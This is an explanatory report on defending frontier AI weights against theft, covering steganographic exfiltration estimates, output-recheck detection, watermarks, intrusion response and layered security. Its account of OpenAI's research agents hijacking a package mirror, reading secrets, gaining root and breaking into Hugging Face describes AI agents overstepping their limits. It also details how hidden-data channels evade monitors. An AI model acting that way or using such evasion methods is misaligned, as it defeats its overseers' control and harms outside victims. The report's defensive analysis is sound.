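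Much of that improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On a set of school maths problems, Haiku corrected 23.3% of its answers with Opus's help and 19.1% when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the figures were 7.9% and 6.5%. Customers would get little benefit from the stronger model, so this design makes sense mainly for a model the developer considers too dangerous to offer any other way. Better compression could also help a thief fit more stolen information into each bit.

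### How long a theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a simple formula for the length of a theft. Their thief already controls the inference server and can read the weights, but can't walk out with a drive. The defender allows out only traffic that looks like ordinary answers. The thief therefore has to use steganography, which means hiding data inside ordinary-looking messages, and sends the answers to accounts that they control. The theft takes T days:

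T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

If the defender has a chance p of detecting the theft on any one day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a text-only service |
|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the weights | 2.88 × 10^13 bits (3.6 terabytes) |
| c | Fraction of that size left after compression | 1 without compression, 1/32 with it |
| E | Data sent to each user per day | 240,000 bits (ten pages of text) |
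| N | Accounts the thief uses each day | 200,000 |
| s | Fraction of the output that can carry hidden data | 0.1 |
| p | Chance of detection per day | 0.001 |

With these values, the thief moves 600 megabytes a day. Without compression, the theft takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, and has about a 0.25% chance of success. If the thief first compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size, the theft takes 187.5 days and has about an 83% chance of success.

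The 83% depends on very weak detection. At a 0.1% daily chance of detection, the defender would need an average of 1,000 days to notice a thief using 200,000 accounts. Raising the daily chance to 1% cuts the thief's chance of success to about 15%. The number of accounts matters just as much. With 2,000 accounts, stealing even the compressed weights would take 18,750 days, or about 51 years. A developer that verifies its customers' identities may therefore gain more time than one that only tightens its limits.

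The formula also treats detection as equally likely however active the thief is, but a thief who opens more accounts to finish sooner would probably attract more attention. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge leaving out the work of compressing the weights on the victim's own servers, which the defender might notice.

### Images, voice and video

A thief can take out far more data through services that send more than text. A 1.5-megabyte image contains 50 times as much data as ten pages of text. The table uses Brown and colleagues' assumptions about how much data an average user receives each day.

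| Daily output per user | Time to steal full-size weights | Time at 1/32 of the size |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 187.5 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

One image per user helps the thief more than 32-fold compression does. It raises the chance of stealing the full-size weights from 0.25% to 89% if the daily chance of detection stays at 0.1%.

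A developer can avoid much of this risk by generating images, voice and video on separate servers. The server that holds the language model's weights then sends them only text, so its limit can stay low. The weights of the image and video models could still leave at the faster rate, so this works best if the language model is more valuable.

### How far weights can shrink

Brown and colleagues claim that a thief could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with minimal loss. Companies already compress models by up to about four times to run them more cheaply, but those models have to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training.

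The researchers tested this on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family. They evaluated the repaired copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
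| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 10.7 | 48.5 |

The claim of 16-fold compression comes from the smaller model, which was compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, or closer to 14-fold. That copy lost only 1.6 points on MMLU after repair training that used about 0.014% as much text as the original training. A model that started with random weights and received the same repair training scored 25.6, about the same as guessing, so the copy's ability came from the compressed weights. However, the copy became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, so MMLU may understate the damage.

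The larger model lost 5 points at 5.3-fold compression and 22 points at 10.7-fold. These results don't support the paper's suggestion that larger models are easier to compress, though they don't prove that they are harder, because the larger model received only a twentieth as much repair training.

That suggestion, like the most extreme compression factors, is based on reconstruction error, the average difference between the original numbers and the compressed ones. By this measure, Meta's Llama-3-70B could shrink 160-fold. Brown and colleagues did not run full evaluations on the Llama 3 models, so it is unclear whether such a copy would work. Even the compression to 1/32 of the original size in their theft estimate, or 0.5 bits per parameter, is slightly beyond anything they tested on MMLU.

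The better-supported results give the defender more time. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the text-only theft takes 431 days and succeeds 65% of the time if the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, or 1.3% of the time if it is 1%. At the larger model's 3.01 bits, the theft takes 1,129 days. Defenders should still plan for roughly 14-fold compression, because a thief may accept a somewhat worse model and could spend more on repairing it.

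### Checking answers by running the model again

Readers usually can't tell whether someone has hidden data in an answer's wording. A 2025 system designed by Rinberg and colleagues checks answers by rerunning the model on a separate server.

A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers that its software generates from a starting value called the seed. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose almost exactly the same tokens. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens, and the second server can detect the changes.

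The outputs of honest servers occasionally differ too, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. The system therefore estimates how likely an honest server was to produce each token, and flags the unlikely ones. The intruder can then hide data only at positions where the checker would accept more than one token, about 2% of positions in the experiments. If two tokens are acceptable at each of those positions, each choice carries one bit, so an answer of 500 tokens can hide about 10 bits.

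Checking an answer takes less time than generating it, because the server can process the finished answer in one pass instead of token by token. The server also doesn't have to check every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

The researchers tested two Llama models and two Qwen models, ranging from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the intruder could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity without detection, which would make theft more than 200 times slower.

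The paper gives two different false-positive rates. The rate is below 10^-2 (1%) in the abstract but 10^-2 percent (0.01%) in the main text. For 500-token answers, a 1% rate would wrongly flag five tokens per answer on average, while a 0.01% rate would flag one token in every 20 answers. The abstract may have left out the percent sign, since the paper's charts show the rate in percent.

An example in the paper also has the wrong unit. In it, a 1-terabyte model could leave in about one day if traffic is "1000Gb" a day, and checking would extend this to more than 200 days. The one-day figure is correct for 1,000 gigabytes a day. At 1,000 gigabits a day, the theft would take eight days without checking and about 1,600 days with it.

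The 200-fold slowdown applies to a thief who could otherwise fill every answer with stolen data. Brown and colleagues assume a thief who uses only a tenth of the output, so reducing that share (s in their formula) from 0.1 to 0.005 makes the theft only 20 times slower. The compressed text-only case then takes 3,750 days instead of 187.5, and the chance of success falls from 83% to about 2%. The two papers measure capacity differently, so this comparison is rough.

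These bounds hold only if the intruder controls the inference server but not the systems around it. A trusted system has to log every prompt, answer and seed in a record that nobody can alter, and block any outgoing message that doesn't answer a prompt. The bounds also fail if the intruder can predict which answers the checker will sample, or can send signals in other ways, such as by varying the timing of answers.

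The intruder also must not control the seed, because an intruder who does can encode data in the choice of seed. The paper's main text allows outside users to choose seeds but its appendix does not, and a developer should follow the appendix.

The checking server has to be trustworthy too, and it adds another copy of the weights to protect. But it needs to send out little more than a verdict on each answer, so its egress limit can be very low.

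The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely token, which leaves more room for hidden data. The system also detects hidden data without stopping it from leaving, unless the developer holds back each answer until it passes, which would add a delay for users.

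### Changing and marking the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights. One was to train a model so that its weights were harder to compress, but they became only 3% to 10% harder. If the stolen file grew by the same percentage, the 187.5-day theft would take between 193 and 206 days.

Another defence, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, regularly changes the weights without changing the model's answers. Unlike CloakLM, which moves the weights around in memory, this method changes their values, so pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. But Brown and colleagues found that a thief can mathematically undo much of the change. In a test on one layer of a small Qwen model, they recovered useful weights after tens of training steps. Recovering the whole model was much harder, so the defence may still make the thief do more work.

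They considered forensic watermarks the most promising of the three. A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a particular copy, for example by recording which data centre held it and when. Adding one to a single layer took a tenth of a second on one GPU. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, the researchers could still read the watermark's 128-bit message without errors.

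A watermark can help the owner trace a stolen copy to its source if the owner can obtain it, but it doesn't prevent or slow the theft. It would be useful after a public leak like Mistral's, but not if a foreign state kept the weights secret. The researchers didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark. They also report no test against their own compression method, which alters the weights far more than light training does.

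### Routes around the limit

Some legitimate transfers involve as much data as a theft of the weights would, such as when developers copy finished models to new data centres, save checkpoints to remote storage or make backups. An egress limit low enough to delay a thief would also block these transfers, so the developer has to make exceptions, and an intruder who can use an exception avoids the limit. The developer can reduce this risk by opening a fast connection only for an approved transfer to a fixed destination, or by physically moving the data on encrypted drives, as the SL5 draft requires for large transfers out of an enclave. Anthropic also blocks staff and programs from writing weights to cloud storage outside its own security perimeter.

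Limits on inference servers don't protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. An intruder with a researcher's credentials might copy a checkpoint from a research cluster that has no such limit. Rinberg and colleagues also describe an intruder who takes an encrypted backup from a separate service and then needs only the decryption key from the well-protected network.

Someone inside the building can avoid the network, since 3.6 terabytes fits on a single drive. Redwood Research's post recommends searching everyone who leaves and making staff work in groups, but acknowledges that physical theft remains possible. An intruder could also use the model without taking the weights, by running it on the developer's machines for as long as the access lasts.

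Egress limits offer almost no protection for small files. The 16-megabyte private file that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face would leave in less than 40 minutes at the rate of 600 megabytes a day in Brown and colleagues' text-only example. Even with output checking, a 256-bit decryption key would fit in about 26 answers of 500 tokens if each answer carried 10 hidden bits.

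## Detecting an intrusion and responding

Egress limits delay a theft, but the delay helps only if defenders notice the intruder in time and someone has the authority to act.

### What defenders watch

Defenders look for intruders in four main kinds of records. Almost anything an intruder does can also have an innocent explanation.

| Record | Possible sign of an intruder | Possible innocent explanation |
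|---|---|---|
| Identity use | A program's credential suddenly lists every secret it can read | An engineer is moving secrets to a new system |
| Network flows | One machine tries to connect to hundreds of others | The company is taking an inventory of its machines |
| Host behaviour | A program that serves web pages gains root access | An administrator is repairing the machine |
| Access to weight stores | An unfamiliar identity reads a whole checkpoint | A researcher has started a new experiment |

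A sequence of actions often reveals more than any one of them. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) examines tools that criminals use to test stolen Amazon cloud keys. Some first query the cloud service for the key's owner, then list the available AI models, then try several of them. An ordinary application is already set up to use a particular model, so it has little reason to do all three.

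Refused requests are also useful evidence. Hugging Face's controls denied 84 attempts by OpenAI's agents to use stores of credentials and cluster keys, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A machine that processes datasets should rarely request cluster keys, so even a few refusals would justify an alert.

Inference servers are relatively easy to watch because they do only a few predictable things, so defenders can list the programs and connections they expect and investigate anything else. Activity on research clusters is less predictable. OpenAI, for example, gave its research containers different network rules for different tasks, and the agents inside them could have a command line, a browser and a way to install software. Hacking tests are probably the hardest to watch, because an agent that scans the network may be doing what the test requires.

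### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company records a million sessions a month, and ten of them belong to an intruder. Its detector catches 99% of the intruder's sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about ten of the intruder's sessions and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,000 is real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take about ten full-time staff.

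The company can reduce the false alarms by waiting until two or three detectors of the same quality flag the same session.

| Detectors that must agree | Intruder's sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

These figures hold only if the detectors make mistakes independently. But an engineer making an emergency repair might log in at night, open new connections and gain root access, which could set off all three. An intruder might also set off only one. Combining signals still helps, but less than the table shows.

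Elastic, which sells monitoring software, matched the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules it already offered. Detecting the intrusion may therefore not have required a new kind of sensor. But Elastic did the matching afterwards, and a match doesn't show how many false alarms the same rules would have raised on an ordinary day.

### How Hugging Face found and studied the intrusion

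Hugging Face uses a language model to separate likely attacks from routine activity in its security records. In July 2026, the company found the intrusion by correlating several of the resulting signals. It ended the intrusion on July 13 by cutting off the agents' access, about two and a half days after they had entered its production systems. The agents had already downloaded private code early that day.

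Hugging Face then had to work out what the intruding agents had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. AI agents running this model analyzed more than 17,000 events, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

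Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work, but a company that needs approval during an attack may get it too late.

AI-assisted analysis still needs checking. Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the campaign lasted and softened its claim that certain datasets contained test answers. It hasn't said how much of the analysis humans verified.

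### OpenAI's three alerts

OpenAI had earlier warnings about the same agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package mirror to exchange notes, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a scan for open ports on the research network. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test and found that agents were using the mirror to exchange notes and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

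The second alert came on July 5, after the agents had overloaded the mirror. This time responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the mirror offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt it, but OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later. It had fixed the mirror without dealing with the agents that had broken into it, and they soon found another way out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the improvised message board or understand its significance.

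The third alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, concerned unusual use of identities connected to the mirror. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read the 956 secrets and gained root access to a host machine. The next day, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

Twenty-two days passed between the first security alert and the decision to shut the tests down. Hugging Face responded much faster, but its judgement was easier because nobody there had authorised the activity, whereas OpenAI's responders were looking at a test in which agents were supposed to attack things. OpenAI's tools had detected the trouble on June 27, so better detection alone might not have changed the outcome.

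### Paging and the authority to stop work

Both companies changed how an alert reaches someone who can act on it. Hugging Face now pages a responder within minutes of a serious alert on any day of the week. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, which may be why the company specifies any day. Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure does not mention any change to who may shut a system down.

OpenAI is expanding software that monitors its models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write while working) for signs of misbehaviour. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. OpenAI expects teams to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

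This rule reverses the decision of June 27, when the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. If it had applied to the alert on July 19, responders might have stopped the agents at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But responders would first have had to identify the right test, and OpenAI didn't connect the alert to a test until later. The company is developing tools to find and halt all tests of a given type, which should make identifying the right one easier. It is also specifying who may isolate systems and approve their return to service.

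OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI knew what to look for when it made this assessment. A company can monitor the reasoning of its own models but not that of an outside intruder, so OpenAI is also adding sensors on host machines and a common set of identity and network records across its research systems.

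### Decoys and planted credentials

A defender can avoid most false alarms by planting something that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A canary token is a decoy, such as a working key to an empty cloud account, that alerts its owner when someone uses it. The owner can put one in a settings file, a secrets manager or a folder beside the real weights.

Decoy credentials can trigger an alert almost immediately after they are stolen. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that offered visitors fake Amazon credentials. An automated attacker took 53 of them over six days and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. A company that checks its alerts once a day would learn what happened too late to prevent much of the damage.

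NVIDIA describes placing canary tokens in pickle model files, so that opening a stolen copy alerts the owner. The alert relies on pickle's ability to run code, which is why many companies avoid the format. The alert also fails if a thief opens the file offline. Decoys outside the model file are therefore safer, although they reveal only intruders who touch them. OpenAI is also adding decoys to its research systems.

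### The Dragos study

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports the results of a test by Dragos, an industrial security company, of whether AI providers were leaking their customers' prompts. Between July and November 2026, the researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and unique fake credentials, so if a person or program used either, the researchers could tell which prompt they came from.

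Dragos found that attackers had stolen data from three providers, beginning in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 Amazon keys. They tested some of the keys within hours (Constantin, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, 2026). The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, which suggests that the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026).

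Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, which tells the provider not to store the prompt. The setting can't stop an intruder from copying a prompt before the provider discards it.

Other leaks involved no break-in. On a marketplace where sellers compete to run models cheaply, some sellers recorded customers' prompts and tried the passwords in them. Separately, systems at a Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so even for about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no collection or no retention. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of the links, someone posted it in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

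The study can't detect a thief who reads prompts but never uses the secrets, so the count of three providers is a minimum. A used key is stronger evidence of theft than an opened link, because a provider's own software may open links automatically. Dragos did not name the three providers, so outsiders can't easily check its findings. The study doesn't show what share of all providers have had breaches, and it covered only stolen prompts, so it provides no evidence about weights.

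Several companies have responded, including OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers. It removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself and that the company is adapting the method for regular use.

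MiniMax, a Chinese developer, said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened some of them, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). It disabled this feature on the routes where it had confirmed the problem, and reported no sign that prompts had reached third parties. But Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told affected customers to treat any secret they had sent to those models as exposed.

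Together AI, another provider, traced a leak to its own AI coding agent, which had accidentally published a credential. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the credential opened a private collection of customer prompts saved for testing. An intruder downloaded the collection, including five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

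### The order of response

Once defenders have confirmed an intrusion, the order of their next steps matters.

1. Stop the activity. It is usually better to disconnect a machine from the network than to switch it off, which erases its memory. If weights are leaving, defenders should cut the connection at once, even if they lose evidence.
2. Preserve evidence by copying disks, memory and logs to a place that the intruder can't reach.
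3. Revoke credentials, including open sessions and signing keys. An intruder who still controls a machine could collect the replacements, so this works best after the first step.
4. Rebuild machines from approved software. Cleaning them risks leaving behind something that nobody has found.
5. Check models and packages for changes by comparing their hashes with values stored somewhere the intruder couldn't alter.
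6. Notify the people and companies affected, even if the investigation is unfinished.

The steps often overlap. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a November intrusion through a flaw in SGLang, the inference engine on its servers. The company revoked all active sessions and administrative credentials, took one service offline and installed a fix on every inference server. It then replaced the remaining credentials and notified users whose data the intruder had reached, including about 100 whose account details the intruder had downloaded. The intruder could also have read requests protected by confidential computing, because the flaw was in software running inside the protected environment.

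Preserved evidence helped OpenAI discover its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, so the notification helped the investigation as well as the victim. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also highlights the two replaced credentials.

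OpenAI's case also shows why companies need to check for altered files. On July 9, agents made the package mirror store their own container image under a trusted name. Any machine that requested the trusted image could have run the agents' code instead, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A hash comparison would catch such a substitution, but not harmful examples that an intruder added to the training data before the company recorded the model's hash.

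### Recovering checkpoints and stolen weights

OpenAI also had to secure the weights of the research model that had driven most of the intrusion. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference for the model and others derived from it. It also moved the scattered checkpoints to restricted storage and began encrypting them with new keys. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the model. OpenAI has not reported that anyone stole the weights.

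New keys protect the stored checkpoints from someone who has stolen only an old key. They also help if a thief has copied an encrypted file but not its key, provided the company destroys every copy of the old key before the thief finds one. They don't help if the thief already has both the file and its key.

The owner cannot revoke stolen plaintext weights, meaning weights that are no longer encrypted. The thief can run them on their own machines without contacting any server the owner controls, whereas a stolen credential is useless once servers refuse it. The owner can ask websites to remove a published copy, but copies people have already downloaded will still work.

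## How much protection the layers give together

A company needs to know how likely an attack is to get past every layer of its defences. The usual method is to multiply the layers' failure rates, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. In that case, if four layers each miss 10% of attacks, all four miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of them, or 0.01%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through this kind of calculation because "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

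### When failure rates can be multiplied

Layers fail independently if an attack that has beaten one of them is no more likely than other attacks to beat the next. A common-cause failure, meaning one event that defeats several layers at once, breaks this condition. Suppose a single administrator account can switch off all four layers, and an intruder has a 2% chance of stealing it. In the other 98% of attacks, the layers fail independently as before. The chance that all of them fail is then:

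0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1^4 = 0.0201, or about 2%

That is 200 times the original estimate.

| Layers, each missing 10% of attacks | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.001% |

A fifth layer lowers the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points, while halving the chance of losing the account lowers it by about one point. Beyond the first two or three layers, keeping the layers independent matters much more than adding more. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, reaches the same conclusion about pairs of safety barriers.

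Layers can also fail together even when they share no components, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose 90% of attackers are amateurs who get past any given layer 1% of the time, and 10% are experts who get past it 91% of the time. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks on average. But an expert gets past all four layers 69% of the time, so about 6.9% of all attacks succeed. A failure rate measured against ordinary criminals is therefore a poor guide to how the same layers would do against a state.

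Separately written programs can share weaknesses too. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) cites this work as evidence of high rates of common-cause failure in software. Buying two firewalls from different companies helps, but probably less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

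*Defense in Depth* (2019) allows for partial dependence with a factor f. If each of n layers fails with probability p, and the failure of one makes the next f times as likely to fail, the chance that at least one of N attacks gets through is:

1 − (1 − f^(n−1) × p^n)^N

With four layers, p = 0.1 and f = 3, a single attack succeeds 0.27% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the chance of at least one success is 24%, compared with 1% if the layers were independent. A company will rarely know its own f, so the formula is more useful for showing how much dependence between layers matters than for calculating a real risk.

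The British psychologist James Reason came up with the picture of layered defences as slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when the holes line up. He used it to explain accidents in fields such as medicine and aviation. Critics, including the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, object that it doesn't explain what the holes are or why they line up. The picture also makes the slices look independent, but one stolen account can open a hole in all of them.

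### Shared causes in an AI cluster

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives the Fukushima nuclear disaster as an example of a common-cause failure. The plant had several sources of power, but the tsunami disabled external power lines, emergency generators and several backup batteries at once. A single cause can also defeat several layers of security in an AI cluster.

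| Shared cause | What can fail together | What separates the layers |
|---|---|---|
| One identity system | Access to the weights, the firewall settings and the security logs | A separate login system for the logs and for the service that releases decryption keys |
| One kernel version | Every container's isolation, and the monitoring software on each host | Virtual machines for risky code, and network limits on separate hardware |
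| One cluster administrator | Isolation, network rules and alerts | Different people in charge of each, and two-person approval for changes |
| One supplier | Every product that receives the same faulty or malicious update | A second supplier for at least one layer, and staged updates |

OpenAI's agents found a shared cause of this kind in July 2026, when they stole cloud credentials that gave access to secrets belonging to both the package mirror and the security monitoring tool. OpenAI now recommends independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack. It also wants extra protection for the control systems, because it expects models to attack them directly.

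RAND counts a layer as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after an intruder had completely defeated all the others. Reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system's security. A company could apply this standard by giving its testers the cluster administrator's credentials and asking them to get a dummy weights file out. If they succeed, all the layers that the administrator controls count as only one layer.

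### What RAND's five levels require

RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also has everything in SL1 and SL2. The table lists some of the requirements.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the requirements | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, a second login check, and software updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | Not specified |
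| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, tests by outside attackers, responders on call at all hours, and security updates on production systems within 21 days | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that make copying hard, staff screening, and critical updates on production systems within seven days | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, a 24-hour wait before changes to code that handles weights, and about 100 security staff | 4 |
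| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network or sealed in special hardware, supervised access for everyone, and very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

Even SL3's seven-day patching deadline would have been too late for LMDeploy, which attackers exploited within 13 hours. That is a good reason for SL3 to require a second layer that doesn't depend on patching. RAND asks for four layers at SL4 because it expects state attackers to have many zero-days.

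Some of the numbers may need revising. As an example of an SL4 limit, RAND suggests capping the data that leaves each year at 5% of the size of the weights. For a 3.6-terabyte model that is 180 gigabytes, so a full copy would take 20 years to leave, but a copy compressed 14-fold would take about 17 months. RAND says more research is needed to set the threshold accurately.

### Levels reached by late 2026

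On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said neither was fully at SL3.

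Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The criticism is fair because an outsider can miss protections as well as gaps. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account.

Anthropic's statements point to a similar rating, however. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes the company's claim to be highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups and corporate spies. SL3 should stop both of these groups, but it should also stop insiders, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report excludes sophisticated insiders from its safeguards' coverage. OpenAI had copies of research checkpoints outside central storage until July 2026, which SL3 does not allow.

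*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier developers slightly higher, as broadly equivalent to SL3, but also lists recent lapses. In April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company announced its limited release. Reaching a model is different from copying its weights, but under SL3, contractors with such access should be as secure as the developer.

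The evidence suggests that the two companies are close to SL3 and well short of SL4. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Extending the levels to research ideas

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. To protect its insights, a company first needs suitable protection for its weights, partly because the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. It can still choose different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

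Insights are harder to contain because they are in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The main protection is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and measures include travel restrictions and on-site housing.

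The study relied on the judgement of 20 workshop participants and on eight interviews. Participants and interviewees were most worried about people, including employees who give something away in casual conversation. None of the limits on outgoing data would stop such a leak.

### Laws and voluntary commitments

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to state which attackers their security should stop, including outside criminals and insiders. For unreleased weights, the code lists measures such as a register of every storage location, encryption, and confidential computing where feasible. Signatories must report serious security breaches, including exfiltration of weights, within five days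 of learning of them.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they keep insiders and outsiders from transferring unreleased weights. A theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so a theft by a state that causes neither may never become public through this law. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a particular RAND security level.

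Developers' own frameworks are sometimes more specific. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed weight security among the elements they share. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework matched more capable models with higher security levels, from about SL2 to about SL4, but only as recommendations.

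### Objections to adding layers

Some engineers object that security tools have flaws of their own. OpenAI's package mirror was meant to reduce outside access, but the agents got out through it, and attackers reached LiteLLM through a security scanner. The earlier arithmetic supports this objection, since a fifth layer reduced the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. If the new tool runs with administrator access and adds a 0.1% chance that an intruder takes it over and disables everything else, the company ends up less secure. A new tool should therefore have as few permissions as possible, and a company that already has several layers should often remove a shared dependency before buying another product.

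Stricter security also slows research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce productivity the most. In the 2026 study, those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense agreed that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they differed on whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) also reports that better protection could cost OpenAI and Anthropic heavily.

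Competition makes this harder to resolve. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 is appropriate for current models and that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would overtake it. This reasoning supports common rules more than it supports weak security. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) call on the federal government to treat frontier developers' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

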